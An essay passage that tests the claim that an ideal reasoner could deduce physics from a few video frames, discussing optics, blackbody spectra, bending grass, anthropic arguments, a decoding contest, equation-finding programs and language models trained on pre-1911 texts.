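Diffraction, the slight spreading of light as it passes through an opening, is better evidence for waves. In a webcam with an f/2 lens and pixels 3 micrometres wide, diffraction would spread a point of blue light over a disc about 2.2 micrometres across and a point of red light over one about 2.9 micrometres across. Both discs would fit inside one pixel. An ideal reasoner might still notice that red blurs more than blue if it had enough sharp edges to average over. But lenses also have flaws that blur each colour differently, and a reasoner that doesn't know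 the lens can attribute the whole difference to those flaws.

The largest gap is between a theory of light and Maxwell's equations, which are about electric charges, currents and magnets. Maxwell connected electricity and magnetism with light because a speed calculated from electrical measurements matched the measured speed of light. The picture shows no charges or magnets at work, and it can't show the speed of light, because light crosses two metres in 7 billionths of a second while the shutter stays open for a sixtieth of a second. The brightness of the glints on the drops doesn't help, because it can be explained without electricity or magnetism. Augustin-Jean Fresnel treated light as vibrations in an elastic medium and worked out in 1823, four decades before Maxwell's equations, how much of it a surface reflects at each angle.

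### Three numbers for each spectrum

Light from any point in the scene has a spectrum, an amount of energy at each wavelength. A camera pixel reduces the spectrum to three weighted sums. If S₁, S₂ and so on are the amounts of light in narrow bands of wavelength, and r₁, r₂ and so on are the sensitivities of the red channel to those bands, then

red value = r₁S₁ + r₂S₂ + r₃S₃ + …

and the green and blue values are similar sums with different weights. Fu, Souza and colleagues (2024), in *Limitations of Data-Driven Spectral Reconstruction*, work with 31 bands between 400 and 700 nanometres. Three equations cannot determine 31 unknowns.

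Two very different spectra can produce identical readings in a camera. In a simplified example with four bands of light, the camera's blue channel adds bands 1 and 2, its green channel adds bands 2 and 3, and its red channel adds bands 3 and 4. The spectra 3, 1, 3, 1 and 1, 3, 1, 3 both give a value of 4 in every channel, even though each is bright where the other is dim.

Fu and colleagues found a real case of two points with nearly the same colour but different spectra, in a photograph of a genuine red pepper and a fake one. A point on one pepper had red, green and blue values of 86, 21 and 10, and a point on the other had 86, 21 and 8, but their spectra differed substantially in the red. A neural network trained to recover spectra from colour pictures gave almost the same answer for both, and it was wrong about both. These networks had scored very highly in competitions, probably because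 such matches are rare in everyday scenes. This suggests that a program that has seen many spectra can infer quite a lot from three numbers, but a reasoner on its first three frames has seen none.

A lens bends blue light more than red, so the three colour channels don't line up perfectly near the edges of the picture, which produces colour fringes. According to Fu and colleagues, these fringes can help to separate spectra that would otherwise look identical, provided the program has an accurate model of the lens. One commenter hoped to learn from the picture that the red channel responds most strongly at about 1.35 times the wavelength of the blue, and the green at about 1.14 times. Suppose the lens is simple and the bending power of its glass varies with 1/λ², a common approximation, where λ is the wavelength. The reasoner can measure the offset between blue and green and the offset between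 green and red. Dividing one by the other cancels the unknown strength of the effect, but leaves a single equation for two unknown ratios.

A participant in another discussion suggested that the reasoner could first work out the lens from the way it distorts edges. An opponent asked how the reasoner would know what shape the edges should be. A picture of a fence might answer that, because if every bar bows away from the centre, lens distortion is a simpler explanation than a fence built with curved bars. A picture of a lone apple in front of a plain wall doesn't provide that kind of evidence.

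### Sunlight and quantum theory

Another proposed route leads from sunlight to quantum theory. A hot body glows with a spectrum that depends almost entirely on its temperature T. Max Planck found the formula in 1900:

brightness at wavelength λ ∝ 1 / (λ⁵ × (e^(hc/λkT) − 1))

Here the constant k relates temperature to energy, and Planck's constant, h, sets the size of the packets in which light carries energy. Classical physics gives T/λ⁴ instead, so the predicted brightness grows without limit at short wavelengths. Physicists call this failure the ultraviolet catastrophe.

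titotal objects that the machine doesn't know what temperature is. This seems a weak objection, because the reasoner could treat hc/kT as one unnamed constant and adjust it to fit. Nor does it need to see ultraviolet light, as one commenter assumed. At the Sun's temperature, the classical formula makes sunlight 3.2 times as bright at 450 nanometres as at 600, while Planck's makes the two nearly equal. A threefold difference is hardly subtle.

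The webcam records only the sunlight left after an apple of unknown colour has absorbed some of it and three filters of unknown sensitivity have blocked some more. Most cameras then rescale the red and blue channels to make white things look white, which removes much of the evidence about the colour of the light source. Any of these steps could introduce an unknown factor of three. And a threefold discrepancy is a problem only for someone who already has a classical theory of heat and light that predicts something else.

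Even a perfect spectrum of visible sunlight would barely distinguish Planck's formula from the one Wilhelm Wien proposed in 1896, which is the same but without the "− 1". For sunlight, the two differ by 0.4 per cent at 450 nanometres and by 2.2 per cent at 650. The decisive measurements came from the far infrared, where the two formulas differ greatly. Ordinary cameras have a filter that blocks most infrared light, and their glass absorbs much of the ultraviolet.

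Some commenters hoped the superintelligence could detect absorption lines, the narrow gaps that atoms leave in a spectrum. Hydrogen's red line removes about as much sunlight as a completely dark gap 0.4 nanometres wide would. A camera's red filter lets through a band roughly 100 nanometres wide, so the line makes the red channel about 0.4 per cent darker everywhere, which looks exactly the same as a filter that lets through slightly less light.

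Shot noise may be a more promising clue, but it would look the same whether separate photons arrived at random or a smooth wave of light knocked electrons loose one at a time in the sensor. Physicists first ruled out that kind of wave explanation in 1977, using light from single atoms.

### The bent blade of grass

Yudkowsky's boldest suggestion was that a superintelligence might guess general relativity from one frame that showed "the statics of a bent blade of grass", meaning the balance of forces on it. It takes three frames to detect an apple's acceleration, but a drooping blade is already holding up its own weight, so a single picture might reveal a downward pull.

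The simplest model of a blade is a thin, naturally straight rod, clamped horizontally at one end. Romero, Ly and colleagues (2021), in *Physical validation of simulators in Computer Graphics*, explain that the shape of such a rod depends on one number:

Γ = ρAgL³/(EI)

In this formula, ρ is the density, A the cross-sectional area, g the strength of gravity and L the length. E is the stiffness of the material, and I depends on the thickness and shape of the cross-section. When Γ is small, the drop of the tip divided by its horizontal reach is about Γ/8.

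Romero and colleagues made a rubber rod 4 millimetres thick and measured its droop at different lengths. They knew the density and the strength of gravity, so they could find the stiffness by matching their measurements to the theoretical curve. Someone who knew the stiffness and density could find the strength of gravity the same way. Someone who knew none of the three could get only a combination of them from the picture. A 10-centimetre length of this rod has a Γ of about 11. On the Moon, a rod of the same size would droop into the same shape if its rubber were six times as dense or a sixth as stiff. The picture shows the rod's thickness and length, at least in proportion to each other, but not the separate values of the remaining quantities in ρgL/E.

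A still picture also has no time scale, and g is an acceleration. A film of the blade swaying would fix this rather neatly. A uniform rod that swings slightly, at ω radians per frame, obeys ω² ≈ 12.4 EI/(ρAL⁴). Combining this with the formula for Γ gives

g ≈ Γω²L/12.4

and the stiffness and density cancel. The reasoner could then compare the pull on the grass with the acceleration of the apple, and a match would be good evidence that the same thing affects both. For a 10-centimetre blade whose tip drops by a tenth of its reach, one complete swing takes about five frames. This is a better use of grass than Yudkowsky's, but it takes more than one frame.

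Inferring gravity from the bend of a blade of grass also requires a blade that would be straight if it weighed nothing, but real grass grows into curves. *Inverse design of an isotropic suspended Kirchhoff rod* proves that for any curve in which a uniform rod might hang under gravity, there is exactly one natural shape, the shape the rod would have without its weight. Romero, Bertails-Descoubes and colleagues (2018), in *Inverse design of a suspended Kirchhoff rod*, give the example of an intricate tangle that sags into a perfect helix. They assume a known material and known gravity. A reasoner that knows neither can't determine gravity from the blade's shape alone, because every strength of gravity comes with some natural shape that fits the picture perfectly, including zero gravity, where the blade simply grew the way it looks.

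A reasoner could prefer the strength of gravity that makes the natural shape simplest. But that shape is hard to calculate accurately from an image. Tong, Hao and colleagues (2025), in *Inverse Design of Planar Clamped-Free Elastic Rods From Noisy Data*, tried to find a rod that would sag into a handwritten letter "A" they had photographed. The exact solution depends on how the curvature changes along the rod, and on how that change itself changes, so small errors in the photograph can greatly alter the answer.

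Growth and uneven stiffness make a bent stem's shape even harder to interpret. *Post-buckling behaviour of a growing elastic rod (2018)* took a shape caused by uneven support along a rod and matched it by varying the rod's stiffness or growth instead. Khizar, Montagnon and colleagues, who work with real plants, write in *When Obstacles Bend* (2026) that a stem's resistance to bending "cannot be read off an image". They push on the stem with a force sensor while a camera records its shape. Even then, a single push hardly distinguishes a stiff base with a steep taper from a softer base with a gentle taper, so they push at several heights.

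Programs that extract physics from a single picture avoid the problem by taking gravity as given. *Physically Compatible 3D Object Modeling from a Single Image* (Guo, Wang and colleagues, 2024) describes an object's appearance at rest as the result of its material, the forces on it and its natural shape. Many combinations of these produce the same appearance, so the program needs the material and the forces as inputs and calculates only the natural shape.

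A whole lawn is more informative than one blade. titotal accepts that a simple model of grass with a downward force would produce shapes like those in the picture. If weightless blades were equally likely to curve up or down, a hundred blades that all curve down would be 100 bits of evidence against weightlessness. But the rule "blades grow with a downward curve" predicts the same lawn without any force. Even if a force does bend the grass, an accelerating floor would bend it in the same way as a planet's gravity, so the lawn gives no reason to prefer curved spacetime to F = mg.

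### Somebody built the camera

Some commenters argued that the existence of the camera and the reasoner is itself evidence, apart from anything in the pixels. Somebody built both and connected them, and most conceivable laws of physics would probably never lead to this. Suppose, with invented figures, that real physics produces camera builders in one world out of a thousand, and a simpler rival produces them in one out of a million. The camera's existence then favours real physics by a factor of a thousand, or about ten bits. The reasoning is sound, and the true factor could be far larger.

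This argument helps where the film gives the least evidence, on how gravity varies with distance. If the law were F = mg everywhere, matter would fall forever in one direction and never gather into stars and planets. Under an inverse-cube attraction, the slightest disturbance would send a planet into its sun or away from it. The physicist Paul Ehrenfest used this kind of argument in 1917 to explain why space has three dimensions. A reasoner that treats its builders' existence as evidence therefore has grounds to prefer an inverse-square attraction to both alternatives, even though the constant pull is simpler and fits the apple equally well.

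One commenter argued that apples and grass could not exist in a purely Newtonian world because they depend on chemistry. The argument has some merit. Under the classical laws of electricity, an electron circling a nucleus would radiate away its energy and spiral inwards in about a hundred-billionth of a second, so atoms need quantum theory. But they don't need general relativity. At the surface of the Sun, Einstein's correction to Newton is about two parts in a million, and without it stars would shine and planets would orbit almost as they do now.

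Another commenter deduced a speed limit by arguing that if minds that can build AI are possible, some of them would already have taken over the universe unless something slowed them down. But such minds might instead be rare, or ours might be among the first.

The camera counts as evidence only if the reasoner regards itself as a physical thing that needs an explanation. A hypothesis in Solomonoff induction only has to output the pixels, and a flat world with a sliding red patch does that without any builders. People naturally see themselves as physical things that need explaining, but AIXI doesn't, because its design places it outside the world it models.

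A world can also contain a reasoner without having physics like ours. The Game of Life is a cellular automaton whose rule fits in two sentences. An empty cell comes alive if exactly three of its eight neighbours are alive, and a live cell survives if two or three are. Mathematicians have proved that patterns in it can carry out any computation. titotal makes the same point with Minecraft, a video game in which players could in theory build a powerful AI out of blocks. Our laws have an advantage only if beings who could build a reasoner arise much more readily in our kind of world than in such simple ones. An ideal reasoner could find out by simulating every candidate law, but no machine could simulate billions of years of history for each one.

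### Rendered apples and simulated worlds

But titotal claims to know "for a fact" that nobody could derive general relativity from the post's two pictures, because the graphics code that produced them contains no law of gravitation.

That inference is too quick. A printed table of Mercury's positions is evidence for general relativity, even though the printer's software contains no law of gravitation. Several commenters similarly replied that the models of the apple and the grass must have come from somewhere. Someone who had seen real grass decided how the blades should droop, so the picture contains information about a world with gravity.

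The reply holds only for what artists copy. They copy what they can see, and the difference between grass moving under Newton's physics and under Einstein's is too small to see. Rendering also removes much of the optical evidence. Renderers commonly trace rays of light that carry three colour values instead of a spectrum, so a drop of water bends all three by the same amount and produces no coloured fringes unless somebody adds them deliberately. One defender of the claim conceded that a machine would probably not get to general relativity from these pictures, because they lack the traces of spectral lines and diffraction that a photograph might contain. Another commenter answered that noise would hide such traces even in photographs from a good ordinary camera.

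titotal also draws a more general conclusion. A reasoner has to consider that its whole world may be a simulation, and whoever runs a simulation of a falling apple would include only the simplest laws that serve the purpose. It therefore can't argue that apples might turn out to be impossible without general relativity, since simulated apples can exist under any laws at all. A reader of the post thought art was an even bigger problem, because an animation need not follow any physics.

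A critic objected that people who run simulations have limited computing power, so they would choose laws that need little of it, which may not be the shortest laws to write down. This is a fair correction to titotal's appeal to simplicity. It doesn't make general relativity a more likely guess, though, because general relativity takes a lot of computing power to simulate and makes no visible difference to an apple.

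The argument from the builders still holds, since a simulation needs a computer and somebody to program it. A reasoner that suspects it is in a simulation can ask what laws would produce such programmers. But the answer would concern the programmers' world, whose laws may be quite unlike those of the simulation, and it wouldn't help predict where the apple will be in the fourth frame.

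## Attempts by people and machines to recover laws from data

Simulated worlds are useful for testing the apple claim because their builders know the laws and can check any guess. In June 2022, a LessWrong post, *Contest: An Alien Message*, set human readers a test of this kind. Its author accepted that working out a universe from a few frames of video might be easy for Solomonoff induction, but wanted to know whether minds with limited computing power could do it. Readers had two weeks to find a short program that would reproduce an unlabelled file, and they could work together.

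### A message that readers decoded in two days

The file contained 134,080 bits, about a thirtieth as many as the First Grid in *That Alien Message*. Readers began much as the story's characters do, by looking for the length at which the pattern repeats. When one of them drew the bytes (groups of eight bits) as a picture eight columns wide, one column stayed bright almost all the way down, which suggested units of 64 bits, a common size for storing decimal numbers. Decoding the file in the usual format for such numbers gave 2,095 values, all between −4 and 4.2. Random bits would have produced numbers of wildly different sizes.

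The first three numbers were 1.3, 2.1 and −0.5, and most of the next few were short decimals as well. Commenters noticed that some numbers were followed by their own negatives and that others were half of an earlier number. One compared every number with every other and found that many were related to a number about 73 per cent as far into the file, so the rule had to reach further and further back. A commenter called harfe played with these patterns until a complete rule emerged. It takes the next two unused numbers, x and y. If either is larger than 2 in size, it writes x/2 at the end of the list and moves on one place. Otherwise it writes

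xy + 1, x − y, y − x

and moves on two places. Starting from 1.3, 2.1 and −0.5, the rule first halves 1.3 and 2.1 to get 0.65 and 1.05. The next pair is −0.5 and 0.65, which gives 0.675, −1.15 and 1.15. harfe's program reproduced the file exactly, two days into the contest.

The program is roughly 300 characters long, or 2,400 bits, while zip could only shrink the file to about 80,000 bits. Standard compression therefore missed nearly all of the structure, which gives some support to the view that a picture could have a far shorter description than its file size suggests.

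In *Alien message contest solution*, the organiser counted the result as a point in favour of intelligence but thought the puzzle had been a little too easy. The supposed aliens stored their numbers in the same format as the readers' computers, and the file recorded every step of the process instead of a few measurements of a much larger system. The apple video has neither of these features. The contest also had almost no bridge rules, since the numbers in the file were the whole state of the simulated world. The data had no noise either. If every number had been off by a few per cent, nobody could have noticed that one was exactly half of another.

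One sceptic, whose earlier doubts had helped to prompt the contest, complained that those doubts had never applied to trivial encodings. In the sceptic's view, an arbitrary file is hard to read because so many readings are possible. The organiser partly agreed, and suspected that some people had rejected the ordinary number format despite the evidence for it, because the story about aliens had reasonably led them to expect something else.

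Somebody then posted a harder puzzle, *Challenge: A Much More Alien Message*. The hidden program was about as long as the solution to the first one and used only whole-number arithmetic, but it took nearly ten minutes to run. Solomonoff induction takes no account of running time, so the second puzzle is hardly more difficult than the first for an ideal reasoner, but a person has to wait nearly ten minutes to test each guess.

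### Programs that search for equations

In 2009 Michael Schmidt and Hod Lipson of Cornell University published a program that rediscovered laws of mechanics from measurements. Yudkowsky dismissed the program as mostly rigged when a LessWrong post cited it in support of the apple claim.

Schmidt and Lipson used motion tracking to record weights on springs and swinging pendulums, including a double pendulum, which moves chaotically. Their program therefore started from positions and angles instead of pixels. It searched for a quantity that stays constant as the object moves, such as energy. To do this, it generated random formulas, kept the best ones, and altered and recombined them over many generations.

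A search of this kind can easily return meaningless formulas, because many formulas stay constant for trivial reasons. The program therefore checked whether a formula also predicted how the measured quantities change relative to each other. For an apple at height h moving at velocity v, the conserved quantity is ½v² + gh. If that stays constant, a small change in height divided by the accompanying change in velocity must equal −v/g, which the program could compare with the data. A trivial formula such as h − h makes no such prediction.

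The program's success with the double pendulum was impressive, since it was given no laws of physics. But the researchers chose what to measure, which affected what it found. It tended to find energy laws when given positions and velocities, and it found equations of motion when given accelerations. It also solved the double pendulum much faster when it could reuse pieces of the laws it had found for simpler systems. A mind seeing its first three frames would have to make these choices itself.

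*Pixel2Phys* (Li, Yao and colleagues, February 2026) automates more of the work. Its system starts from video and uses four copies of a language model, by default GPT-4o. One plans, one extracts quantities from the video, one searches for equations and one tests them. If the equation is poor, the planner can change the quantities or the search, and the process repeats.

The copies have tools, however. A ready-made vision program outlines the moving objects, and the equation search starts from a library of possible terms. If z is a quantity taken from the video, the search assumes that its rate of change has the form

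dz/dt = c₁ + c₂z + c₃z² + … + cₙ sin z + …

and looks for coefficients that fit the data while leaving as many of them as possible at zero. For moving objects, Li and colleagues used simulated videos of five systems. The program learned from the first 200 steps of each and then had to predict the motion over 1,000 steps. In the last column, 1 would be a perfect prediction.

| System | Found all the true terms | Wrong terms, on average | R² over 1,000 steps |
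|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | Yes | 0 | 0.991 |
| Cubic | Yes | 0.39 | 0.989 |
| Circular | Yes | 0 | 1.000 |
| Van der Pol oscillator | Yes | 0.99 | 0.995 |
| Glider | No | 3 | 0.9995 |

Pixel2Phys is clearly an advance on an earlier method, which found all the true terms in only three of the five systems and added more wrong terms in four. The glider is the most relevant case for the apple claim, though, because the program predicted its motion almost perfectly even though its equation included three wrong terms.

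Li and colleagues also tested the program on six recordings of real phenomena, four of swirls in a fluid behind an obstacle and two of oscillating chemical reactions. Each had fewer than 300 frames. The program trained on the whole recording and then had to reconstruct it from the first frame, so this doesn't test whether it could predict anything new. They also report that it recovered gravitational laws from real videos with cluttered backgrounds. They list the library's terms as powers and products of the measured quantities, sines, cosines and exponentials. Such a library can express a constant pull, but it has no inverse-square term, so a program could not use it to find Newton's law of gravitation unless a person or one of the agents added that term.

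With three frames of the apple, this method gives only one acceleration, at the moment of the second frame, because the program estimates a rate of change from the frames before and after. By then an apple released at the first frame has fallen 5.4 millimetres and is moving at 0.33 metres per second. Its acceleration could be a constant 9.8 metres per second per second, 30 times the speed, or 1,800 times the distance fallen. Each of these laws has a single term and fits the measurement exactly. A fourth frame would rule out the last two, which predict accelerations of about 20 and 39 at the third frame. With only three frames, a preference for fewer terms can't distinguish between the laws, so the reasoner needs another reason to consider a constant simpler.

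### Predicting orbits without finding gravitation

As with the glider, a larger experiment found a gap between predicting a motion and knowing its law. For *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (July 2025), Vafa, Chang and colleagues trained a transformer, the type of neural network used in language models, on simulated planets moving under Newton's law. The network had 109 million adjustable numbers. The training data contained ten million sequences of 1,000 observations each, or about ten billion positions, and the network learned to predict the next position in a sequence. For solar systems outside the training data, its predictions had an R² above 0.9999.

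To find out whether it had learned about gravity in the process, Vafa and colleagues gave it the true forces at 1 per cent of the points on orbits from our own solar system and trained it to supply the others. A network that was already working with something like Newton's law should have needed very little help, but its forces were poor. They then trained it on forces from 10,000 solar systems, and used a program that searches for formulas to find the law that best described its answers. They did this for five separate samples of solar systems, and got five different laws. Two of them were

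F ∝ cos(cos(2.19m₁))

F ∝ sin(r + 8569.2 + 1/m₁)

where m₁ is one of the two masses and r the distance between the bodies. Three of the five laws left out the distance altogether. When a comparison model received the true masses, positions and velocities directly, the same formula search recovered Newton's law from every sample.

The test may be a little unfair, because Newton's force depends on the masses of both bodies, and the network had little chance of inferring the planets' masses from their positions. A planet's own mass has almost no effect on its orbit, for the same reason that heavy and light apples fall alike. But this can't explain the missing inverse square, which can be inferred from the orbits, and which a network that had learned the rest of the law would have reproduced.

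The failure reflects the learner's limits more than the data's. Newton derived the inverse-square law from orbits, and other programs have done so since. In 2023, for example, Pablo Lemos and colleagues trained a network on 30 years of positions of the Sun, planets and large moons, then used a formula search to turn what it had learned into Newton's law of gravitation. They had built in Newton's second and third laws of motion and the assumption that space is the same in all places and directions, so the network only had to find the force.

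Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, looked for the minimum that has to be built into a model. They began with a likely cause of the original failure. Vafa and colleagues had divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and given every bin its own label, so an untrained network had no information about which bins were close together. Liu and colleagues found that the trained network had only partly learned this (the best match between its labels and real positions had an R² of 0.86). It can't have represented distance accurately, which makes an inverse-square law hard to express.

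They replaced the bins with ordinary numbers and added noise during training so that the network learned to recover from its own small errors. What it learned then depended on how many past positions it was given. With the last 100, it learned something like Kepler's description of orbits as ellipses, encoding the size and shape of each ellipse almost perfectly (R² of about 0.998) and the force less well (about 0.9). With only the last two, it learned something like Newton's description of orbits in terms of force, encoding the force almost perfectly (about 0.999) and the ellipse less well (about 0.9).

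Their explanation is that Newton's laws are local in time. For a short interval Δt, they give

next position ≈ 2 × current position − previous position + acceleration × Δt²

so two positions are enough to predict the third, provided that the acceleration depends only on where the planet is. This is the second difference again. It also makes the result less surprising, because a network that sees only two positions can hardly predict the third accurately without calculating something proportional to the force. Liu and colleagues describe the restriction as a minimal assumption. It is certainly a short one, but it contains a good part of what Newton had to discover.

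Their data were also simpler than those in the earlier study, with a single planet and a star that always had the same strength of pull. They acknowledge that the network never produces an equation, and that they found the force inside it only because they knew what to look for. The network with the longer memory also made better predictions, so a machine trained only to predict the next frame would have done better to keep using ellipses.

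### Training a machine on the physics of 1911

None of these programs had to invent a new kind of theory. In February 2026, at an AI summit in New Delhi, Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, proposed a test that would require it. According to Asia Business Daily's *DeepMind CEO*, Hassabis would train an AI system only on knowledge available up to 1911 and see whether it could come up with general relativity, as Einstein did in 1915. "If that is possible, that would be AGI," he said, meaning artificial general intelligence, or a machine with the full range of human mental abilities.

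A more formal version of this "Einstein test" appeared in May 2026. A committee of experts would choose a breakthrough without telling the system's makers which one, and assemble everything people knew before it. The system could also request experiments. Human assistants would supply the result of any experiment that was possible at the time, and would carry out feasible new ones that the system designed. To pass, the system would have to produce a theory formally equivalent to the historical one, or better. The testers could tell it which problem to work on, but under the proposal they should avoid drawing attention to facts that only hindsight makes important.

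By 1911 the library would include Maxwell's equations, special relativity, Riemann's geometry, Eötvös's measurements, the discrepancy in Mercury's orbit and Einstein's first thoughts on the equivalence principle, from 1907. A machine that passed would have covered the last four years of Einstein's route, starting with nearly everything that a film of an apple leaves out. Its success would therefore be very little evidence about what could be deduced from three frames of video. It would be good evidence for Yudkowsky's broader view that human scientists are slow to see what their data imply, particularly if the machine needed much less than four years.

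A failure would also be limited evidence, since a stronger system could succeed where a weak one failed. *Can AI Follow In Einstein's Footsteps?* (2026) suggests that if AI systems could rediscover old theories and find the hidden laws of artificial worlds, but still made no comparable advance in real physics, the obstacle might be that the remaining physics is too complicated or impossible to test. An artificial world would also come closer to Yudkowsky's scenario than an old library does, because its designer could give the machine three frames and nothing else. To match the scenario, the machine would still have to start with no knowledge of the kinds of laws that worlds tend to have.

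### Models that stop in 1900 or 1930

A few people have already built language models from old texts. Zhang Jiaxin's 2026 article in a Chinese science newspaper, *AI能否实现“爱因斯坦式”的科学突破* ("Can AI achieve an 'Einstein-style' scientific breakthrough?"), describes several attempts, drawing on a report in *Nature*.

Michael Hla, an independent researcher, trained a model called Machina Mirabilis on text from before 1900 and tried to get it to produce quantum mechanics and both theories of relativity. He described observations to it, such as the photoelectric effect, in which light knocks electrons out of a metal. For general relativity, he also supplied the thought experiment of a person in a closed lift, which had helped lead Einstein to the theory. Most of the model's answers failed, though a few were intriguing. One answer about the photoelectric effect suggested that light breaks up into many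 independent pulses, which is close to the idea of a photon, but the model didn't develop this. Zhang reports that it was usually imitating the phrases of its sources without grasping how the phenomena were related.

The model may have produced one good sentence among many bad ones by chance. A reader who already knows about photons can pick it out, but the model had no apparent way of ranking it above the others. In the terms of the apple claim, the model had generated a hypothesis without assigning it much weight.

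The historical models are also far smaller than leading models, so their failures are weak evidence about AI in general. *Time Machine Experiments* (2026) lists four of them and describes Talkie, whose texts stop before 1930, as one of the largest, with 13 billion adjustable numbers. But the historical models had far more data than the machine at the webcam. Talkie trained on 260 billion tokens (words or pieces of words) from books, newspapers, scientific journals, patents and court cases. At about four characters per token, that is some 50,000 times as many bits as three uncompressed frames, and many of those bits come from people explaining physics.

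Later knowledge is surprisingly difficult to keep out of a model trained on old documents. Nick Levine and colleagues, who built Talkie, found that it could sometimes answer questions about the 1950s. Old documents may carry the wrong date, and scanning and sorting them introduces further mistakes. A modern introduction to an old book could also contain a good deal of later knowledge. Asking an up-to-date model to pretend that it is 1911 doesn't solve the problem, because *Time Machine Experiments* notes that such instructions don't reliably suppress later knowledge.

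*A Language Model from 1913* (2026) tests for leaks with questions about 2,344 events between 1700 and 2025. If a model whose training data should end in 1913 can name a later event, later text has leaked into that data. The paper also measures how well each model predicts text about the events, which should be harder for events after the model's cutoff date. The historical models' predictions mostly did get worse around that date, but the paper adds that this measure can't rule out leakage. That is a serious problem for a test of general relativity, because a single misdated textbook page would contain the whole answer, and thousands of questions about wars and elections could easily miss it.

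### Recognising a theory without the names

An experiment from October 2026 shows how much difference it makes when a model has been trained on the history. *Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* gave a language model with 20 billion adjustable numbers pairs of rival explanations and asked which of the two was a reinterpretation of the existing theory. Three of the five pairs were historical, including Einstein's relativity and Lorentz's theory of the aether, the medium that was supposed to carry light. The other two were invented for the experiment. Some trials used the real names. In others the researchers replaced every name with a meaningless one, and either kept or removed the figures for how well each explanation fitted the data. Guessing would be right 50 per cent of the time.

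| Pair | Real names | Disguised, with figures | Disguised, no figures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relativity and Lorentz's aether | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Quasicrystals and twinned crystals | 100% | 50% | 42% |
| Dark energy and grey dust | 67% | 42% | 50% |
| Two invented pairs | 83% | 25% | 38% |
| All 60 trials | 87% | 48% | 53% |

With the names hidden, the model did no better than chance overall. It beat chance on relativity, probably because the formula 1/√(1 − v²) is so famous that the model could recognise it whatever letters were used. Without relativity, the score in the disguised trials with figures drops to 35 per cent.

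Memory can't be the whole explanation, because the names also helped with the invented pairs, which have no history to remember. Perhaps a descriptive name hints at the kind of explanation it belongs to. The details are uncertain, because the test used only 12 trials per pair and one fairly small model. Still, the result is a reason to distrust any demonstration in which a modern language model "discovers" relativity from data. The same concern applies to Pixel2Phys, whose language model was trained on text about pendulums and gravity. Li and colleagues acknowledge that a model asked directly for an equation mostly recombines material from its training. But their system stayed accurate when they substituted smaller language models, which suggests that much of its accuracy comes from the tools and the procedure.

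### Zahavy's argument that language models cannot jump

Zahavy (2026), a researcher at Hassabis's company, doubts that better versions of today's language models would pass the Einstein test. Zahavy's January position paper, *LLMs can't jump*, starts from a diagram that Einstein drew in a letter to his friend Maurice Solovine. In the diagram, a line jumps from sense experience up to a set of axioms, and further lines lead from the axioms down to testable consequences. Zahavy accepts that a language model could plausibly work out the consequences if given Einstein's assumptions, but argues that the difficulty is in getting to those assumptions.

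Zahavy distinguishes three kinds of reasoning: deduction applies a rule to a case, induction draws a general rule from many cases, and abduction invents an explanation for a surprising fact. Before 1915, Mercury's orbit was the only known anomaly in Newton's theory, so Einstein had too few unexplained data to find general relativity by induction. He couldn't deduce its axioms either, because deduction starts from axioms. Instead he used abduction, imagining physical situations and what it would be like to be in them. Zahavy argues that language models are "structurally incapable" of this and need to be connected to simulations of the world that obey physics consistently.

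The history is broadly correct, but as Yudkowsky argued, Einstein also drew on existing knowledge of other laws of physics. Zahavy makes the same point about Maxwell's equations and special relativity, so it is odd to count only the anomalies as data.

Zahavy's argument is also less general than it sounds. It is partly directed against the view, which Zahavy associates with the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber, that discovery is a search for the shortest program that explains the observations. An ideal reasoner doesn't need to jump to new axioms, because it starts with every computable set of them. It may still lack the evidence to choose between them, but abduction wouldn't supply that evidence. The problem Zahavy identifies is real for actual machines, which have to find hypotheses before they can weigh them, but one physicist's biography can't settle whether language models are incapable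 of solving it. Hla's results fit the argument, but they fit equally well with the simpler explanation that the model was small.

Ian Leslie, who writes the newsletter *The Ruffian*, welcomed the paper as an unusually specific contribution to a tiresome debate. He complains that sceptics redefine reasoning whenever a machine succeeds at it, and that enthusiasts answer every objection with "not yet", which no evidence could refute. The second complaint also applies to some defences of the apple claim, since a defender can always say that a superintelligence would notice something in the pixels that nobody else can think of.

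A recent result in mathematics makes it harder to distinguish deduction from a conceptual leap. In May 2026 an AI refuted an 80-year-old conjecture of the mathematician Paul Erdős. Sendhil Mullainathan, one of the researchers behind the orbit study, told *Nature* that this was a genuine conceptual advance, because the AI had introduced small new abstractions instead of trying every possibility. According to Zhang, Mullainathan also said that the AI was still combining ideas from the existing literature, and did not equate its advance with Einstein's leap.

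Mullainathan thinks a machine that could do what Einstein did would have to combine what people already know, data from the real world, and an understanding of how to manipulate mathematical objects. He would also judge such machines by how simple their theories are and how much they explain, not just by how accurate their predictions are.
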